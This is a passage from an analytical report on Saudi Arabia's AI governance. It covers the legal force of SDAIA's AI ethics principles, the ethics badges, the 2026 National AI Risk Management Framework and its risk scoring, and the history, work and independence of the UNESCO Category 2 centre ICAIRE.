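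### Legal force

The principles are non-binding guidance. They cover public, private and non-profit organisations and individuals that develop or adopt AI. Baker McKenzie gives a wider scope that also includes workers, consumers and anyone else affected by AI, but giving a patient, for example, the same duties as a developer makes little sense.

Cabinet Resolution 292 gives SDAIA the authority to write AI policies and standards and to monitor compliance. In the principles, however, SDAIA ties the measurement of compliance to an optional register. It may follow the progress of registered organisations, review their voluntary reports and make recommendations. The text contains no fine or other penalty for organisations that don't register or that break a principle.

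The wording still causes confusion about whether the principles are binding. GCC BDI points out that they seem obligatory in some places and optional in others. For example, SDAIA tells organisations to appoint people to oversee AI ethics but does not require them to register. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Saudi Arabia*, describes SDAIA as an "enforcement authority" but lists the principles under studies and recommendations. White & Case concluded that compliance is not mandatory, partly because the text was still a draft. That conclusion also fits the final version, because registration is optional and there is no penalty.

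Conduct that breaks a principle can still have legal consequences if it also breaks a binding law, such as the Personal Data Protection Law. SDAIA may also work with other government bodies to apply the principles in the sectors they supervise. For instance, a health regulator could make following some of the principles a condition of approval for medical software, but the obligation would then come from the regulator's rules.

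### The state's own use of AI

The lack of enforcement matters most when the state uses AI. The principles cover public bodies, and SDAIA advises against mass surveillance but does not define the term. A ministry could say that a camera network was for traffic control or crowd safety and that the advice did not apply. If the ministry never joined the register, outsiders would have no way to challenge that decision under the principles.

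SDAIA also has a conflict of interest, because it monitors compliance with principles that cover its own systems, such as the algorithms for the two holy mosques. That alone is not evidence that SDAIA has broken any of the principles. But they do not require an independent body to examine government systems or publish its findings, so the public has to rely on the state's account of its own conduct.

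There is a reasonable case for flexible guidance. The same document has to cover a spam filter and a cancer detector, and detailed legal requirements could burden a small company without making its product safer. Guidance is also easier to update. SDAIA did not need a new law in January 2024 to issue two versions of its guidelines on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. One was for government employees and the other for the public. Flexible guidance also fits the national strategy, in which SDAIA promised investors welcoming rules.

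The argument works better for startups than for the police or a ministry. Government agencies will not move abroad to avoid strict rules, and people cannot choose a different police force if they dislike how it uses AI. Saudi Arabia could keep flexible guidance for most companies while imposing binding limits and independent checks on the state's most intrusive systems.

### The ethics badges

SDAIA has offered rewards to encourage compliance. By December 2024 organisations could assess themselves on its National Data Governance Platform, as El Independiente's *Saudi Arabia shows leadership in AI ethics with online self-assessment tool* (2024) reported. SDAIA also offers five badges, which Zawya's *SDAIA grants accreditation certificate to AI service providers in Saudi Arabia* translates as conscious, adoptive, committed, reliable and pioneer. The badges are valid for one year and reflect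 how well an organisation has applied the principles. The best performers can also receive an accreditation certificate.

SDAIA gave certificates to 40 organisations at a meeting in Riyadh, according to Alriyadh Daily's *SDAIA's National Data Management Office Director Awards AI Service Provider Accreditation Certificates*. That report was online by January 2025, so the scheme began before 2026. Alghamdi said in September 2026 that Saudi Arabia had launched the badges that year, but he may have meant a new version.

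A badge gives a company a reason to document its work, and the one-year limit encourages it to keep doing so. The badge is less useful as evidence that a product is safe. The 2023 principles allow SDAIA to consider either internal or external assessments, and a buyer would need to know which kind a badge was based on. The scheme also gives no information about organisations that never apply, which may include those with the most to hide.

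### The 2026 risk management framework

In 2026 SDAIA added the National AI Risk Management Framework, a method for deciding which risks need attention first. It builds on the seven principles and covers government and private organisations. Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations* dates the framework's publication to April 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority adopted National Framework* (2026) gives 14 July as the date of adoption, and Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026) reported the launch that day. The US International Trade Administration's undated note *Saudi Arabia ICT* calls the framework a draft. SDAIA may have released a draft in April and adopted it in July, which would explain all four accounts.

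Gowling WLG, a law firm, describes five phases in which an organisation defines what the system is for, identifies the risks, assesses them, decides how to treat them, and keeps monitoring the results. Ismail (2026), in *SDAIA launches ‘National AI Risk Management Framework’*, counts four because she combines identification and assessment.

In the assessment phase, the organisation gives each risk a score from 1 to 4 for likelihood and another for impact, and multiplies them:

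risk level = likelihood × impact

A likelihood of 1 means a chance below 1 percent a year, 2 means 1 to 10 percent, 3 means 10 to 50 percent, and 4 means 50 percent or more. Impact runs from low (1) to catastrophic (4). A total of 1 or 2 is a low risk, 3 to 6 is medium, 8 to 12 is high, and 16 is catastrophic.

The breast cancer prototype shows how much the risk score depends on what the organisation chooses to count. If thousands of women use the programme in a year, it will almost certainly miss at least one tumour. Counting any such miss gives a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 3, for a score of 12, a high risk. The chance of missing one particular woman's tumour is much smaller, so counting that instead lowers the likelihood to 2. The impact stays at 3, and the same software scores 6, a medium risk.

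Multiplication can also make very different risks look alike. A rare catastrophe scores 4 (1 × 4), the same as a minor fault that is almost certain to happen (4 × 1). Both count as medium, although most people would want to put more effort into preventing the catastrophe. Organisations therefore need to look at the two scores separately as well as at their product.

After scoring a risk, an organisation can avoid it, reduce it, transfer part of it to an insurer or supplier, or accept it. A contract with a supplier does not remove the organisation's own duties. SDAIA's worked example is a government agency that uses a language model to help draft internal reports. Staff check every output and enter no sensitive information, but SDAIA still identifies eight risks, all medium.

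The framework gives organisations a more practical procedure than the 2023 principles but, like them, it is guidance. Gowling WLG calls it a flexible governance tool with no performance benchmarks or rules for testing models, and expects it to influence later decisions on enforcement and liability. SDAIA has begun explaining it to users at a forum for more than 150 specialists from 45 public and private organisations, according to Alriyadh Daily's *SDAIA Showcases National AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

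Stricter rules may follow. AI in Arabia's *Saudi Arabia's Draft Responsible AI Policy Closes Consultation on 3 May* (2026) describes another SDAIA draft that would apply design principles to every AI developer in the country. That report is unconfirmed, and it is unclear whether the policy would carry penalties or bind government agencies.

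## The AI ethics centre under UNESCO's auspices

Saudi Arabia sent UNESCO the proposal for the International Center for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE) in March 2022, six months before the summit, with support from Kuwait and Oman, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia unveils International Center for AI Research and Ethics* (2023). The Saudi cabinet founded the centre in July 2023.

The Saudi Press Agency's closing report on the summit does not mention the centre, and there is no known statement about it from the event. A speaker may still have raised it, since the agency covered only some of the sessions and UNESCO's Fengchun Miao was listed as a speaker. When the cabinet acted in 2023, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Seeks to Include AI Center under UNESCO* mentioned the 2022 summit only in connection with the AI ethics principles.

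Abdulrahman Habib led the work on the principles at SDAIA and later led ICAIRE, according to the OECD's profile of him. UNESCO signed its agreement on the centre at the third Global AI Summit, in 2024.

### From the cabinet decision to the statute

The cabinet approved the centre on 25 July 2023, according to Saudi Gazette's *Riyadh's ICAIRE granted UNESCO Category 2 status* (2023). Riyadh Daily's *ICAIRE Classified as UNESCO Category 2 Center* gives the same date, but Arab News dates the approval to June. The cabinet gave ICAIRE financial and administrative independence and legal personality, which lets it sign contracts and own property in its own name. At this point ICAIRE was a Saudi institution with no formal tie to UNESCO, and the government told SDAIA to complete the talks.

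Saudi Arabia (2023) told UNESCO's Executive Board on 9 October that it had inaugurated the centre in July. The speaker added that Riyadh would soon have a Category 2 AI centre, which makes it sound like a second institution, but other accounts describe only one.

UNESCO's General Conference, the meeting of all its member states, took place in Paris that November. The Saudi culture minister, Prince Badr bin Farhan, presented the centre there on 11 November, and by 17 November the conference had granted it Category 2 status. The vote allowed UNESCO and Saudi Arabia to proceed to an agreement.

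The members voted to give ICAIRE a status that more than 100 centres hold, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi cabinet approves ICAIRE statute*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research* overstates this as the selection of Saudi Arabia "to lead the global AI ethics agenda". IRCAI, a research centre in Slovenia, was already working on AI under UNESCO's auspices, though ICAIRE may be the first Category 2 centre for AI ethics, as Asharq Al-Awsat says.

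On the first day of the third summit, in September 2024, Alghamdi, SDAIA's president, and Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general, signed the agreement that put the centre's Category 2 status into practice. SDAIA's *Announcement of ICAIRE’s Classification as a UNESCO Category 2 Center* (2024) presented the status as new, although UNESCO's General Conference had granted it ten months earlier.

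The cabinet approved ICAIRE's statute on 4 August 2026, completing the last legal step. The official gazette published the 23-article text. ICAIRE may open branches in Saudi Arabia and abroad, work in all UNESCO member states, give technical advice and sign agreements with foreign organisations, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Saudi Arabia Publishes Statute for Riyadh-Based ICAIRE AI Center*.

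Middle East AI News describes the approval as a procedural step that finalised the centre's independence. The cabinet had already granted that independence in 2023, so the statute mainly added rules for using it. ICAIRE had been operating for three years when the statute was approved.

### What a Category 2 centre is

A Category 2 centre works with UNESCO but does not belong to it. The rules for these centres come from a UNESCO strategy reproduced in the *Integrated Comprehensive Strategy for Category 2 Institutes and Centres* (2016) from CRIHAP, a Chinese heritage centre with the same status. UNESCO may have revised some of the details since then.

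A member state starts the process with a written request that must describe the proposed centre's aims, legal status, governance and funding, as well as the kind of cooperation it wants with UNESCO. The General Conference then decides, although in some cases it can let the Executive Board decide. The General Conference must also authorise the director-general to sign an agreement with the country. These last rules appear in the strategy text quoted by an Iranian centre, the UNESCO Category II Center on Health Related Basic Sciences & Human Nutrition. A country can request the status for a centre that does not exist yet, which explains how Saudi Arabia could approach UNESCO more than a year before founding ICAIRE.

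The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, and the Kenya National Commission for UNESCO both say that host states directly finance centres under UNESCO's auspices. ICAIRE can also accept donations, grants, bequests and endowments and charge for its services. No budget for the centre has been found, so it is unclear how much of its money comes from the Saudi state.

UNESCO does not run the centres that work under its auspices. Under the strategy, as CRIHAP reproduces it, they have "legal and functional autonomy", and UNESCO accepts no managerial or financial responsibility for them. UNESCO would therefore not be liable if ICAIRE published a poor study or ran out of money, and a study by ICAIRE is not a UNESCO study.

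UNESCO has the most control when it negotiates an agreement and when it assesses a centre before renewing its status. According to CRIHAP's copy of UNESCO's assessment guidelines, centres are expected to contribute directly to the organization's strategic objectives. A centre could do this while remaining close to its government. Reports on the 2024 signing do not give the length of ICAIRE's agreement, so the date of its first renewal assessment is unclear.

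### What ICAIRE does

The statute gives ICAIRE four fields of work: supporting AI research and development, raising awareness of AI ethics, making recommendations and building skills. Asharq Al-Awsat combines policy with skills and lists international cooperation as the fourth field.

ICAIRE's most visible activity is in training. It now takes registrations for Elevate, the training programme for women. A website that appears to be a copy of ICAIRE's gives 2027 as the deadline for the programme's target and lists Microsoft as a partner alongside Google Cloud. It does not say how many women have been trained.

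The same page lists an AI olympiad for young people, held in Riyadh in 2024 with UNESCO and IRCAI. It had 90 participants from 25 countries, 44 of whom won prizes. ICAIRE also lists a multilingual dictionary of data and AI terms as one of its main projects. It joined the news agencies of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation in running an online workshop on the ethics of using AI in journalism and on "hallucinations", the false statements that AI models sometimes produce. More than 350 media professionals took part.

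There is less evidence of research. The newsroom on the copied ICAIRE site has 12 items, and half are about visits to the centre or television interviews with Habib. Only one presents a finished study, on the future of data centres in Saudi Arabia, which ICAIRE wrote with the Saudi energy think tank KAPSARC. Another invites researchers to join a project on AI ethics principles and practice. The newsroom may not list every publication, but a centre with "research" in its name would normally give its studies more prominence than visits.

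### The proposal with Kenya

ICAIRE's most ambitious international project is a network of centres that would teach AI skills in developing countries. On 23 September 2025 it held a meeting on the idea with Saudi Arabia and Kenya, alongside the UN General Assembly in New York. According to Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event*, each country would offer a centre, the United Nations would help coordinate them, and universities and companies could contribute courses or other support instead of money.

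The governments of Saudi Arabia, Kenya, China, India, Kazakhstan and Trinidad agreed to explore setting up such centres. Cisco, Oracle and the online WorldQuant University promised to work with the network on training. The network's possible members included ICAIRE, Fudan University's AI governance centre in China and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras.

The commitment was modest, because a government can explore a centre without opening or funding it. The hosts wanted a charter for the network in time for the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, but it is unclear whether they finished it. Zawya reports a session in Riyadh with the same hosts and subject. This may have been a second meeting, or Zawya may have given the wrong city for the New York one.

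### The UNESCO forum in Riyadh

ICAIRE had its most prominent role so far at UNESCO's AI ethics forum in September 2026. According to DevelopmentAid's *The 4th Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, UNESCO hosted the forum with Saudi Arabia, represented by SDAIA and ICAIRE. The forum exists to help countries apply the UNESCO Recommendation, so it deals more with policies and institutions than with new principles.

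At the opening ceremony, UNESCO's deputy director-general, Åsa Regnér, warned that governance was struggling to keep pace with AI. Alghamdi argued that countries should share common principles but adapt their policies to national priorities and cultures, Xinhua reported in *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026). That approach could help a small country avoid copying rules written for Europe, but it could also give a government a reason to set aside a principle that limits its own use of AI.

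The forum's clearest result was a joint statement by Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and ICAIRE on 15 September. It followed a closed meeting of more than 60 ministers and other representatives, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026). The statement calls for more international cooperation on "ethical, safe and sustainable" AI, a phrase translated from allAfrica's *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026). Neither outlet reports that the meeting's participants signed the statement, so it is safer to attribute it only to its three issuers.

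UNESCO also planned to launch a new version of its Readiness Assessment Methodology at the forum. Governments use it to report on their progress in AI ethics, and Saudi Arabia completed a report with the first version. The methodology is separate from the readiness framework that SDAIA developed with ITU. Majed Al-Shehri, ICAIRE's acting director general, told the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) that ICAIRE would help translate the new version into Arabic and make it easier for governments to use.

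Al-Shehri, who had taken over from Habib by then, was optimistic about AI in the same interview. He was not concerned by its rapid progress in itself, and said people could deal with any risks. He thought ethics and regulation should advance as fast as the technology, rather than the technology being slowed down. His position is close to that of Alghamdi, who complained in 2020 that the debate about AI was too negative. It is also a strong position for the head of an ethics centre to take, and the published interview gives no evidence for it.

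### Independence from SDAIA

ICAIRE is formally independent. It has its own legal personality, and its board sets its plans and internal rules and monitors its finances, according to the Saudi news site Akhbaar24 (2026).

In practice, SDAIA's president chairs that board. Alghamdi already held both positions at the 2024 signing. Riyadh Daily describes an agreement between the Saudi government, UNESCO and ICAIRE but names only two signatories, Azoulay and, for the government, Alghamdi. Two years later he co-chaired the ministerial meeting at the UNESCO forum as both president of SDAIA and chairman of ICAIRE.

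The centre has other links to SDAIA. Habib was deputy research director at SDAIA before he led the centre. OECD's *The International Center for Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics (ICARE)* (2025), a database entry supplied by the Saudi contact point, lists SDAIA as the organisation responsible for ICAIRE. That entry is older than the statute, but Alghamdi was still chairman after the cabinet approved the statute. The business magazine Economy Middle East counts the centre among SDAIA's most notable efforts on AI ethics.

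None of this is unusual for a government-funded centre, and SDAIA's staff are an obvious source of expertise. The difficulty is that SDAIA both develops AI and makes the rules for it. If ICAIRE's researchers wanted to examine SDAIA's algorithms for the two holy mosques, the chairman of their board would be the head of the agency they were examining. The centre's newsroom lists no assessment of a Saudi government system, although that could reflect its choice of subjects rather than pressure from SDAIA.

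ICAIRE is therefore legally separate from SDAIA but not independent of its leadership. A chairman from outside SDAIA, published accounts and a public list of board members would help. Summaries of the statute do not cover who appoints the board or whether UNESCO has a seat on it.

### Influence and capacity

Middle East AI News calls ICAIRE a "soft power play" to shape international standards for governing AI and raise Saudi Arabia's standing. Saudi officials describe their aims in similar terms. Alghamdi linked the centre to SDAIA's goal of making the country a global leader in ethical AI in a speech at an earlier UNESCO forum, according to Sharikat Mubasher. The culture minister said the 2026 forum reflected the kingdom's "advanced position", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UNESCO AI Ethics Forum Highlights Saudi Arabia's Global Standing, Culture Minister Says*. Asharq Al-Awsat headlined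 an interview with SDAIA that week *Saudi Arabia Moving from Adopting AI Standards to Shaping Them* (2026).

Saudi Arabia can use the centre, ICAIRE, to influence AI ethics by hosting meetings, helping to write joint statements and advising governments that have few AI specialists. However, ICAIRE cannot change the UNESCO Recommendation, which belongs to the member states, and no government has to take its advice. Its influence is likely to be greatest in areas with few alternatives, such as Arabic-language work on AI ethics.

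That is also where the centre could be most useful. Middle East AI News lists Elevate and support for Arabic-speaking countries in North Africa that are developing AI in their own language as the centre's two priority programmes. ICAIRE has met with Arab countries to discuss turning ethical principles into clear standards and practical measures, according to Riyadh Daily's *ICAIRE Discusses Ethical Use of AI with Arab Countries*. A good Arabic assessment method and an agreed set of terms could save months of work for a ministry without its own AI ethics staff.

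A project can build skills and spread Saudi influence at the same time. If ICAIRE's dictionary becomes the standard one, officials in Tunis or Nouakchott will have clearer terms to work with, chosen by a centre that SDAIA's president chairs. The important questions for those officials are whether the work is accurate and whether they can change it. They will be able to check the accuracy of the Arabic version of UNESCO's assessment method by comparing it with the original question by question.
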